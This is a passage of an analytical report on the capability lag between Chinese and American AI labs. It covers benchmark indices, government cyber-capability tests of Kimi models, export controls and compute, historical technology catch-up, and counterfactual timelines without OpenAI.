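The estimated lag is imprecise. The 90% range for K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7, which alone would put the lag anywhere from 2.4 to 6.6 months. The estimate also depends on the pace of progress. Models without reasoning had improved by only six points a year, and at that rate the same difference in scores would have meant a lag of ten months.

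The lag also grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. No Chinese model in the index had beaten K3 by September 1, so by then the lag had grown by about a month and a half since K3's launch.

Small changes in how catching up is defined also affect the estimated lag. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, most of them Chinese, were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. It counted a model as having caught up if its score could plausibly be as high as the American model's. Requiring its central estimate to be higher than the American model's raised the lag to six months. The average difference in scores was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent rate.

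"The American frontier" here mostly means OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-August, the best scores on this index from Google (157.1), xAI (156.2) and Meta (155.2) were all slightly below K3's. By the shorter count, these three companies were between five and six months behind the leaders. Google had delayed its larger model, so its score may understate its ability.

### Why a gap of 3% can be misleading

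Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The best American model was 2.7% ahead in March. On the ECI, the American lead that month was about ten points, or seven to nine months.

Stanford measured the gap in its previous edition using Arena, where people choose between anonymous answers. If the new figure also comes from Arena, 2.7% is a difference of about 40 points between ratings of roughly 1,500. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means little because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing how often people prefer either model's answer.

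Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, estimated the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily reports that the gap fell to about 3% after the September release of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Bloomberg's analysts cited rankings from LiveBench, a set of tests that regularly adds new questions, so their percentages probably compare scores on tests of that kind.

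Such a gap depends heavily on how hard the tests are. If one model scores 90% and another 87%, the second makes 30% more mistakes. By the ECI formula, the same two models would score 50% and 43% on a harder test with the same value of a. The gap would grow from 3 percentage points to 7 with no change in either model.

Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third on its index in July, at a cost of $0.94 per task, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04. scaling01 calculated that this put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier, a much smaller gap than on the ECI. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the index, so scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

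Moonshot's next model, October's K3.1 Pro, compared less well with its rivals. It scored about 46 to 47, which was 11 to 12 points, or about a fifth, behind the leaders (EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026)). Within the previous two months, Bloomberg had estimated the gap at 3%. New American releases may explain some of the difference between these figures, but the choice of tests probably matters more.

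### What the hacking tests found

The British and American governments have tested Chinese models themselves. Their hacking tests are narrow, but developers have less opportunity to prepare for the private ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

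The first part used ExploitBench, a public benchmark with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack. The leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

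In the second part, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The simulation had no defenders, and the institutes could run only some of their usual tests on K3.

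UK AISI says that two American models released in April made some of the largest jumps it had seen, so K3's low score could reflect a lag of only a few months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag by matching each open model to an earlier closed model with similar results. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short tasks. On long attacks it performed similarly to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

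The Decoder suggested that K3 did badly because Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so answers to them would be scarce in any data distilled from Claude. In December, however, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) adds that the first network had antivirus software on every machine. Neither model completed the hardest network.

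Moonshot said in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to attack computers (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). If so, it may have had a stronger version than the one AISI tested. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held while both sides improved. Mythos 5 was about four and a half months older than K3.1 Pro, a gap close to K3's lag on the ECI.

### Private tests and unreleased models

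Developers can choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results for K3 on 35 tests. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tests involved images or agents, and scaling01 found no hacking or serious mathematics tests in the full set. In early results from FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly private mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

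Epoch AI reports that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on public tests. The ECI relies on tests with many public results, so it may understate the lag.

The gap could be larger than public releases suggest, because American labs use their models before releasing them. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and the company gave it a limited release on April 7. Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about as capable, came out on June 9, three and a half months after Anthropic's employees got Mythos Preview. Chinese labs also use their models before releasing them, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays affects the gap. scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing in the United States adds about a month.

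All these lags measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. A Chinese model may take longer than that to match the best American one. In July scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview 11 months after its release if the national trends continued, or just under nine months after it if Moonshot or Zhipu kept up its own faster pace.

### Export controls and the tenfold compute gap

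In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. A year later it restricted the A800 and H800, slower chips Nvidia had made for China. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, which has made it harder for Chinese manufacturers to replace Nvidia's products.

Chinese companies can get around the controls. Trade data suggest that smugglers took about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Companies can also rent computing power through the cloud. But shortages may be getting worse for some labs. In November, EconoTimes reported that American limits could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 until 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

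Funding also widens the gap. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford, puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion. According to Epoch AI's analysis, many Chinese labs have about a tenth of the compute of the American leaders. Epoch AI considers three ways to make up for this shortfall and doubts that they would be enough.

Richer labs have an advantage in inventing better methods. Most of the compute at AI companies goes to experiments, so richer labs can test more ideas, and some inventions help most at large scale. They also pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts the typical salary of a junior researcher at around $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

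A lab could instead copy others' methods. It would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and its rivals would improve in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do much of the research themselves. The American labs can also copy Chinese inventions, especially published ones, and an improvement that doubles both sides' efficiency does not narrow a tenfold gap between them.

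Distillation is different because it mostly helps the lab that is behind. Epoch AI expects a severalfold saving in compute. If that made a lab's compute go three times as far, for example, a tenfold shortage would become roughly threefold.

With some extra time, a Chinese lab has already made up for much of its compute disadvantage through efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as much. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even GPT-4, which scored 22 points lower than K2.5, took more than three times as much compute.

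### What do Chinese lab leaders think?

Chinese experts disagree about the gap, and few sound triumphant. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI quoted Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, as saying that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". This fitted the evidence at the time, as the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown from four months or less for R1 to about eight for DeepSeek-V3.2. K3 later reduced the lag.

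China Daily, a state newspaper, quotes a more optimistic estimate from Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University. He thinks China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. The change on the ECI is smaller, from a lag of 14 months at its largest to more than four months for K3.

In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, who used to run a government telecommunications research academy, called Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning, tool use and original innovation. He said Chinese chips use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each. Tang said China still had to catch up in advanced chips and basic model design, and should make more breakthroughs of its own. Both men blame a shortage of original ideas as well as chips. They may hope to attract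 research funding, but a state newspaper would have had little reason to exaggerate China's weaknesses.

### What does a steady lag prove?

If Chinese labs depended on American ideas, one would expect a steady lag. For example, if every advance began in the United States and took five months to reproduce, Chinese models would always be about five months behind.

It fits a shortage of chips just as well. Suppose that labs in both countries use four times as much compute each year and that their methods become three times as efficient. Their effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A Chinese lab with equally good methods but only 1/r of the compute would be behind by:

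lag in months = 12 × log(r) / log(12)

A tenfold shortage produces a lag of 11 months, and a threefold one produces a lag of about five. The lag stays the same as long as the ratio does, even if the Chinese lab learns nothing from an American one. The growth rates are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, Chinese labs have made up for part of a tenfold shortage, whether through their own inventions or borrowed ones.

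The changing lag suggests that ideas spread quickly and that chips matter more afterwards. R1 came out soon after o1, when adding reasoning to a strong model took little compute. The lag then grew during 2025, as American labs had more compute to put into the same approach. This is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek would have pursued reasoning so soon without o1.

Comparing models trained with similar compute helps separate the effect of chips from the effect of methods. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, both from summer 2025, each took a little under 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimates. Qwen3 scored 144.8 and gpt-oss-120b scored 140.7. This is evidence that Chinese methods were not much worse, but OpenAI probably didn't put its best work into a model it was giving away, and Alibaba could have learned some of its methods from American labs.

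Some American companies are also behind, which complicates the argument that limited access to chips explains the Chinese lag. Meta and xAI can buy Nvidia's best hardware and read the same papers as everyone else, yet in August they were further behind OpenAI and Anthropic than Moonshot had been in July. Ending the export controls would therefore not guarantee that Chinese companies catch up.

The most informative test would be to observe several Chinese labs with as much compute as OpenAI and Anthropic for a year or two. If chips were the main constraint, the lag should fall to around zero, and Chinese labs should sometimes be the first to show a new kind of ability. If the labs depended on American ideas, the lag should shrink only to the time needed to reproduce an advance, and they should seldom be first.

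A long pause in American releases would be another test. Chinese labs that relied on American examples would slow down once they had used up the existing ones, while labs short of chips would continue at about the same pace and overtake the last public American models.

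## What does China's catch-up in earlier technologies predict?

China launched 5G mobile networks seven months after the first countries did, but it took more than four decades to match Japan's high-speed trains. The recent cases most like AI suggest that Chinese labs can reproduce a foreign advance within about two years, while jet engines and advanced chip-making suggest that catching up in hardware will take much longer. In nearly every case, a foreign leader had already shown that the technology worked, so the record is poor evidence of when China would have moved first.

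### Forecasting from similar cases

Reference-class reasoning means predicting a case from the record of similar cases. To estimate how long a bridge will take to build, for example, a planner starts with the typical time for other bridges and adjusts it for clear differences. This guards against wishful thinking about the details of one project. The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar.

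| Technology | First achieved elsewhere | Matched in China | Lag | Main route | Did China later lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945, United States | 1964 | 19 years | Soviet help until 1960, then own research | No |
| Satellites | 1957, Soviet Union | 1970 | 12.5 years | Own research, building on Soviet missiles | No |
| High-speed rail | 1964, Japan | 2008 | 44 years | Foreign licences and joint ventures | Yes |
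| Solar panels | 1954, United States | about 2008, as largest producer | about 54 years | Imported machinery, engineers trained abroad | Yes |
| Modern electric cars | 2008, United States | 2010 | 2 years | Own research, after years of making phone batteries | Yes |
| 5G mobile networks | April 2019, South Korea and United States | November 2019 | 7 months | Reverse engineering in the 1990s, then own research | Yes, in equipment |
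| Large jet engines for airliners | 1970, United States | not yet | over 56 years | Own research, foreign purchases, espionage | No |
| Chip-making with extreme ultraviolet light | 2019, Taiwan and South Korea | not yet | over 7 years | Own research, since China cannot buy the machines | No |

China went on to lead in four of the six technologies it matched. All four were civilian products that it could make in large numbers for its own market. The Diplomat (2025) puts China's share of the world market at 80% for solar panels and 60% for wind turbines.

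Stealing designs has not been enough for China to catch up in the hardest fields, such as jet engines. In 2021 an American jury convicted a Chinese intelligence officer of trying to steal fan-blade technology from GE Aviation, but when China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023, its engines still came from a Franco-American company.

### How the forecast changes with the cases

The same table supports very different predictions for AI.

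| Cases treated as similar to AI | Predicted lag |
|---|---|
| All eight | A median of at least 16 years |
| Nuclear weapons and satellites | 12.5 to 19 years |
| Nuclear weapons, satellites and high-speed rail, counted from China's decision to build them | 4 to 10 years |
| Electric cars and 5G | 7 months to 2 years |
| Jet engines and advanced chip-making | Over 7 years, with no upper limit |

China's lags in AI have been close to the year or so that its catch-up in consumer electronics would predict, and much shorter than the decade-plus that its catch-up in strategic weapons would predict. GLM-130B matched GPT-3 after 25 months, and Kimi K3's lag of four to five months is shorter than any in the table.

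Much of the variation comes from when China started trying. Chinese railway officials could not have built a bullet train in 1964. They signed the main licensing contracts in 2004 and opened a line for trains running at 350 kilometres an hour four years later. The 44-year lag therefore mostly measures how long China was too poor to want the technology. Chinese AI companies already had money and interest in 2020, so the four-year figure is a better guide to AI.

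The size of the lag also depends on the milestone chosen. China is more than seven years behind in chip-making if measured by the use of extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest patterns. But the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips with older machines by 2022, about four years after Taiwan's TSMC. In mobile networks, the lag shrank with each generation, a trend that a single date would hide. China got 3G more than seven years after Japan, 4G four years after Scandinavia and 5G seven months after the first launch elsewhere. The 3G delay was partly because the government was waiting for a Chinese standard.

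It is easy to pick an example that suits an argument. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites America's four-year nuclear monopoly to support the view that technological leads are short-lived. But the Soviet Union ended that monopoly, with help from spies, and China took another 15 years to test its own bomb.

5G is probably the best single comparison for language models. Engineers from many countries negotiate and publish its standards, much as AI researchers published most of their methods until about 2023. But one or two cases are weak evidence for a forecast, so it helps to know why China's lag has been much shorter in some technologies than in others.

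### Borrowing what others have worked out

*Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), by the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, is the classic account of the advantages of starting late. Gerschenkron argued that it is only half true that advanced countries show poorer ones their future. A latecomer can buy the newest machinery without paying for the failures that led to it, and so can grow faster than the leader did. It also needs a lot of money at once, which banks supplied in Germany and the state supplied in Russia.

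Published research gives AI labs a similar advantage. DeepSeek never had to train a model on as little data for its size as GPT-3, because DeepMind had already published the finding that such models needed more. Gerschenkron's point about money fits less well, because although state-backed institutes supported many of China's large models in 2021, a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek.

His theory explains fast growth better than it explains how a follower comes to lead. Linsu Kim, who studied South Korean industry, described that change in stages. ITIF, an American think tank, quotes Kim's account at length in *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (2024). A country first brings in foreign technology, then spreads it among its companies, then adapts and improves it. Companies that have done this with mature technologies repeat the process with newer ones, until they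 can compete in emerging fields.

ITIF sees China on the same path. China attracted foreign factories in the 1980s and pressed their owners to share technology through joint ventures. Investors set up 6,000 of these ventures in 2015 alone. In 2006 the government published a plan to master 402 core technologies, and it now wants Chinese companies to innovate independently.

Chinese language model developers went through something like Kim's stages very quickly. They spread and adapted the design of Meta's LLaMA within months, and DeepSeek introduced latent attention 15 months after LLaMA's release. But the South Korean companies Kim described usually started with mature products, whereas language models were still changing fast when Chinese labs took them up. Many Chinese researchers also had years of experience with earlier AI, so they were not starting from the first stage.

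According to a review of Kim's book *Imitation to Innovation*, his main conclusion was that private industry achieved South Korea's ambitious goals, with help from policy and culture. He did not think the change was automatic or mainly the government's work. DeepSeek's history fits his main conclusion well.

### Why short technology cycles help latecomers

The economist Keun Lee uses a technology's cycle time, or how long its existing knowledge stays useful, to explain why latecomers catch up in some industries and not in others. Researchers estimate cycle time from the age of the patents that new patents cite. In the *Introduction* (2024) to his book on latecomers, Lee argues that they should start in fields with short cycles, such as information technology, because the leader's patents and experience soon lose their value there. In fields with long cycles, such as pharmaceuticals, old knowledge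 keeps protecting the companies that have it.

Lee (2024), in *Coevolution of Firms with Sectoral, Regional, and National Systems*, compared three companies with the rivals they overtook:

| Latecomer and leader | More patents than the leader | As reliant on its own earlier patents | Higher sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung and Sony | 1995 | 2002 | 2004 |
| Hyundai and Mitsubishi | 1998 | 1998 | 2001 |
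| Huawei and Ericsson | 2007 | 2008 | 2012 |

Each latecomer began by borrowing technology. Huawei first sold imported telephone switches, then in 1991 made its own by taking a foreign one apart. All three companies then cited their rivals' patents less and their own more, and they overtook those rivals in technology three to nine years before overtaking them in sales. Hyundai was slower to improve the quality of its patents. Lee thinks this was because much of the knowledge in carmaking comes from experience and takes longer to copy.

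He concludes that "you cannot catch up if you only keep catching up". A company that follows the leader's path stays behind unless it moves much faster, so it needs a path of its own. Chinese carmakers seem to have found one. Foreign brands held more than half of the Chinese market through decades of joint ventures. They lost that majority when local companies took the lead in electric cars, which do not need the engines that foreign companies had spent a century improving.

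The evidence for this sequence is limited because Lee chose only companies that succeeded. He says such cases are so rare that these three may be nearly all of them. But he leaves out companies that tried their own path and failed, so his comparison cannot show how often the strategy works.

By Lee's theory, AI models should be a good field for latecomers. A leading model loses its place within months, and a lab that never built the previous generation can still build the next. But short cycles can also hurt a latecomer that learns too slowly, because what it learns soon becomes useless. Baidu, which started early and then fell behind, may be an example.

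Chips are a problem for the theory. China still trails in them, even though chip technology also changes quickly and South Korea and Taiwan used that to catch up. This is probably because Samsung and TSMC could buy the best equipment from abroad, while export controls keep Chinese manufacturers from buying it. A few companies have spent decades accumulating the knowledge needed to build this equipment. Fast change therefore seems to help latecomers only when they can buy the equipment they cannot make.

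AI labs face the same condition indirectly, because they need chips to train models. Luong estimates that the largest American training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used 1.5 × 10^25, or 3% as much. *Summary and Concluding Remarks*, the last chapter of Lee's book, adds that technology transfer gets harder as a country nears the frontier. Transfer is already getting harder in AI, because the leading American labs now treat their training methods as trade secrets.

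### Innovation behind the frontier

Dan Breznitz and Michael Murphree are more doubtful that China would want to lead. In *Run of the Red Queen* (2011), they argued that China had prospered by staying just behind the frontier. Interviewed by Fang in *All the Running China Can Do*, Breznitz gave the example of Apple's laptop chargers. Apple designed the computers, but engineers in China did the research that made the chargers smaller and more reliable.

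He blamed the lack of entirely new products on "structured uncertainty". Chinese officials disagree about what policy is for, so they tolerate many kinds of business but may suddenly punish one of them. Companies therefore avoid expensive research that would take years to pay off. They would rather make quick improvements to proven products, and investors prefer to fund that work too.

In *Review of Dan Breznitz and Michael Murphree's Run of the Red Queen*, Zhang (2015) praised the book's research, which included 209 interviews in three regions. But Zhang found the book's title misleading because its own examples, such as Huawei, showed companies moving up to more advanced work rather than staying in place. Huawei's later success in 5G supports this criticism.

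The argument still describes much of Chinese AI, where most investors before 2025 wanted products soon. DeepSeek is the obvious exception, because its founder's wealth protected it from that pressure. Breznitz's account of divided production applies less to AI models, because whoever trains a model does most of the work. A Chinese lab therefore cannot specialise in making someone else's design, as a charger factory can. The account fits the chip supply much better, because Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes them and the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced chipmaking machines.

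### How innovative is China now?

The 2014 *Harvard Business Review* article "Why China Can't Innovate" blamed rote learning, Communist Party control and weak protection for inventions. ITIF replies that Westerners once called the Japanese imitative too. The sceptics had evidence at the time. CSIS's *Is China Leading in Global Innovation?* reports that from 2008 to 2017 China paid $185.2 billion for foreign intellectual property and earned only $12.2 billion from its own.

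ITIF tried to measure innovation more directly (summarised in Atkinson, 2024). It randomly chose 44 of the 679 Chinese companies among the world's 2,500 largest spenders on research, and scored each from 1 (a pure copier) to 10 (ahead of the world). The average was 6, which ITIF described as perhaps two years behind with some original work. Zhipu and the carmaker BYD scored 8.

ITIF also judged ten industries. It rated China ahead in nuclear power, level in electric cars and batteries, and near the lead in AI. It placed semiconductors among four industries where China lagged and had made only modest progress.

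The scores depend on the team's own judgement, and big research spenders are probably more innovative than the average Chinese company. ITIF also wants tens of billions of dollars a year in American public investment, so it has a reason to make China look formidable. Its definition of innovation includes new products that are nearly the first in the world, so a very fast follower can score well. Zhipu's score of 8 therefore does not show that it could have led without OpenAI.

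The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) counts the 10% most cited research papers in each field over five years. It splits the credit for each paper equally among its authors, then divides an author's share if they work at more than one institution (*Critical Technology Tracker*, 2024). According to Coughter, the United States led in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003–2007. ASPI found that China led in 69 of 74 in 2021–2025 and had just passed the United States in natural language processing, the field that includes language models.

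ASPI says that its count measures research intensity, not a country's current ability. Experts quoted in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* add that highly cited papers do not necessarily lead to good engineering or commercial success. For example, China ranks first for research on advanced aircraft engines but has yet to catch up in making them. The count may be even less reliable for AI, because it omits discoveries that American labs keep secret.

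Other studies have looked at Made in China 2025, a 2015 plan for ten advanced industries. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* found that China broadly met its goals in only about half of these industries, although many of the goals were very ambitious. Rhodium Group's *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy* says that results followed the plan's ambitions "to a striking degree". Both findings can be true, since China can miss a numerical target and still become a strong competitor. Neither study tests whether Chinese companies had the ideas first.

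*Is China in a High-Tech, Low-Productivity Trap?*, from 2020, found that China was doing pathbreaking work in machine learning and 5G but lagged in chips, airliners and jet engines. That division largely holds six years later, which suggests that money and determination do not help China catch up faster in every technology.

Ding (2024) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that the attention to breakthroughs is misplaced, because a country gains more from spreading a technology through its economy, and that China is weaker at this than its research suggests. Luong is more optimistic about China. She expects cheap open models to spread through its factories and generate data for better models, but she also notes that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software. AI labs therefore lack the large home market that paid for the next round of research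 at solar and battery companies.

### Cases where China moved first

The pattern of following has a few exceptions. Atkinson credits China with the first long-distance communications route secured by quantum physics, which protects messages by making eavesdropping detectable. But researchers in North America had published the basic method in 1984. China was the first to build it on a large scale, after the state decided it was worth the money.

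This makes the historical lags hard to use for predicting how Chinese AI would have developed without OpenAI. China decided to build a nuclear weapon ten years after Hiroshima, when nobody could doubt that one would work. We can't tell from the 19-year lag whether China would have tried by 1964, or at all, if the United States had not. The same problem applies to China's lags behind Sputnik, the bullet train and Tesla's first car. Baidu's failure to act on its own scaling research before GPT-3 is better evidence.

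## How would Chinese AI have advanced behind Google and Meta alone?

If OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed, Chinese labs would probably have reached each of the main milestones since 2020 a few months to two years later than they did. Google had most of what was needed and would eventually have demonstrated most of the same results. Chinese labs might even have built the first reasoning model. These estimates all depend on guesses, but a simple model shows which guesses matter.

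### Two ways to arrive

A Chinese lab can reach an advance by following an American demonstration or by discovering it unaided. The advance arrives at the earlier of two dates:

Chinese date = min(American demonstration + lag, own discovery)

Suppose the demonstration had come d months later than it did. A Chinese lab that was following would have slipped by:

slip = min(d, h)

Here h is how long after the actual Chinese date the lab would have made its own discovery.

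For example, suppose Chinese labs matched an American advance after seven months, and would have needed 20 months from the same starting date without any example to follow. Then h is 13. If the American demonstration had come 18 months late, a lab that waited to follow it would have finished in month 25. A lab working independently would have finished sooner, in month 20, so the slip is 13 months. The Americans would have been first by two months instead of seven. Slower American progress can therefore leave Chinese AI less advanced but closer to the lead.

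The lag can change too, shrinking if the American leader publishes its weights and growing if there is less to copy. If the lag changes by c months, the slip becomes min(d + c, h), which can be negative.

Using average values tends to exaggerate the slip. If d is equally likely to be 6 or 30 months, its average is 18, which gives a slip of 13 months in the example. But the actual slip would be either 6 or 13 months, which averages 9.5.

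### GPT-3

Google was closest to matching GPT-3. It published GShard a month after GPT-3, too soon to have been a response, and its Switch Transformer passed a trillion parameters in January 2021. But neither showed that a model could pick up new tasks from a few examples, which was GPT-3's main attraction. Google's PaLM did, in April 2022. The gaps from GPT-3 to Switch Transformer and PaLM suggest a delay of 8 to 23 months. It could have been longer, since Google had GPT-3 to learn from when it built PaLM.

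The first Chinese projects came from research institutes and large companies whose staff already followed Google's work closely, so a Google paper would have reached them. Investors mattered less at this stage.

Chinese labs had the knowledge and could buy the chips, but they lacked the confidence to pay for such a model. Tang Jie's plan for one had already been delayed two years, so a further delay of one to three years seems plausible, but this is a guess.

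### ChatGPT

Google could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. It announced one called LaMDA in May 2021 and let some members of the public try it from August 2022. Meta released its own, BlenderBot 3, the same month. Google seems to have held back because a chatbot that invented facts could have hurt its reputation and its search business. The estimated delay of 6 to 24 months is therefore mostly a guess about how long such caution would have lasted.

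The audience matters more for ChatGPT than for any other milestone, because its absence would have affected investors and founders more than researchers. Researchers would still have had LLaMA by early 2023, since Meta had probably begun work on it before ChatGPT came out. Five of the seven leading Chinese start-ups, including DeepSeek, were founded in 2023. Without ChatGPT, they might have started later or not at all, and a cautious Google product would have done less to persuade anyone to fund them.

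Chinese companies had the technology for a basic chatbot, and Baidu announced Ernie Bot within four months of ChatGPT. But censorship gave them a strong reason not to go first. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), an essay in Foreign Affairs, relates a Chinese chief executive's joke that the country's models are not even allowed to count to ten. Doing so would include eight and nine, and the state is sensitive about the number 89 because of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Rules in force from January 2023 also required companies to "dispel rumors" that their products generated. A Chinese company might well have waited one to three years before offering the public such an unpredictable product.

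### Reasoning models

In July 2024, two months before o1-preview, DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which used reinforcement learning to prove mathematical statements. Google released its own reasoning model that December. Google must already have been working on something similar, so without OpenAI the first American reasoning model could have arrived as little as three months later than it did, or 18 months later if Google had seen no reason to hurry.

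Google's version would have reached researchers, and DeepSeek needed little else. It had its algorithm, a large enough model and its founder's money, so it would probably have built a reasoning model 3 to 12 months after R1's actual release date. That puts its own discovery 7 to 16 months after o1-preview, compared with 3 to 18 months for Google's demonstration. These ranges overlap so much that DeepSeek could easily have been first, with Google following.

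### Coding agents

Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs software, in February 2025. Google published the code of a similar tool, Gemini CLI, four months later, and Alibaba adapted it for its own agent in July. Chinese labs could therefore get the agent software from Google. Training a model to use that software well was harder, and Google was slower at it than Anthropic. If Chinese labs had only Google and Meta to follow, a delay of 4 to 18 months in their coding agents seems a reasonable estimate.

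Anthropic influenced Chinese labs by demonstrating what was possible, and several of them also seem to have trained on Claude's answers. Without those answers, the lag might have been about three months longer, though this is also a guess.

Chinese labs would have had to create more practice tasks themselves, but they already had some experience doing this. Lambert reports in Interconnects that he heard during his visit to the labs that China's commercial data suppliers were of relatively poor quality, so researchers spent a lot of time building training environments. The labs would probably have produced comparable agents 6 to 18 months later than they did.

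By late 2026 Google would have been a strong leader to follow. Its Gemini 4 Neon scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's current index, level with OpenAI's best model and three points behind Anthropic's, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 (Qi Ruifeng, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, 2026). But Google had its rivals' examples to learn from, and might not have reached that level by then without them.

### What the estimates add up to

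| Milestone | American delay, in months | Own discovery would have trailed by | Chinese slip | Weakest guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 to 23 | 12 to 36 | 8 to 23 | When a Chinese sponsor would have backed scale |
| ChatGPT | 6 to 24 | 12 to 36 | 6 to 24 | How long Google would have held back |
| o1 | 3 to 18 | 3 to 12 | 3 to 12 | Whether DeepSeek would have persisted after early failures |
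| Coding agents | 7 to 21, including 3 for lost outputs | 6 to 18 | 6 to 18 | How much Claude's outputs helped |

Each row removes one demonstration and leaves earlier history unchanged. Adding the four upper limits gives 77 months, which is far too long because it assumes that Google and Meta would have made no progress between milestones. A lab that built its first giant model late could also have used better chips and avoided some early mistakes. As long as Chinese labs' lag behind the American frontier did not grow much, they could not have been delayed much more than the frontier was. A combined delay of one to two and a half years by late 2026 seems plausible, though this is the roughest of the estimates.

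OpenAI's researchers would presumably still have worked in AI. Ilya Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, and Dario Amodei had also worked at Google. If they had stayed, Google would have had more people who believed in scaling up models. But it would also have had less competition, and ChatGPT seems to have pushed Google to release products it had been holding back.

American chip policy might have been different too. The first export controls came nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT, so they were not a response to it. But the physicist Steve Hsu has argued that the Biden administration imposed them partly because it expected AGI very soon (quoted in a comment on Larks (2024), *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*). OpenAI may have contributed to that expectation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies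 have since promoted the idea of a race with China. If Washington had been less worried, Chinese labs could have bought better chips, which would have offset some of the delay.

### The slipstream argument

Toner, Xiao and Ding made the best-known case that Chinese labs mainly follow. They compared China's efforts to a slower cyclist "coasting in the leaders' slipstream" and expected those efforts to slow if innovation elsewhere did. They thought pressure to match American breakthroughs had prompted both Wu Dao 2.0 and Ernie Bot. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind.

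In August 2021, more than 100 Stanford researchers published a long paper on large general-purpose models. Seven months later, BAAI released a similar survey with almost as many authors. Within weeks, a Google researcher found that large sections of BAAI's survey came from other papers without credit.

Part of the essay is now out of date. It said that China was "years, not months" behind, but less than two years later DeepSeek's R1 cut the lag to between one and four months. Foreign developers have since adopted Chinese designs, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's doubts that China could play a leading role. In December 2024, a month before R1 came out, Ding summed up the essay's argument in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) by calling China "still very much a fast follower".

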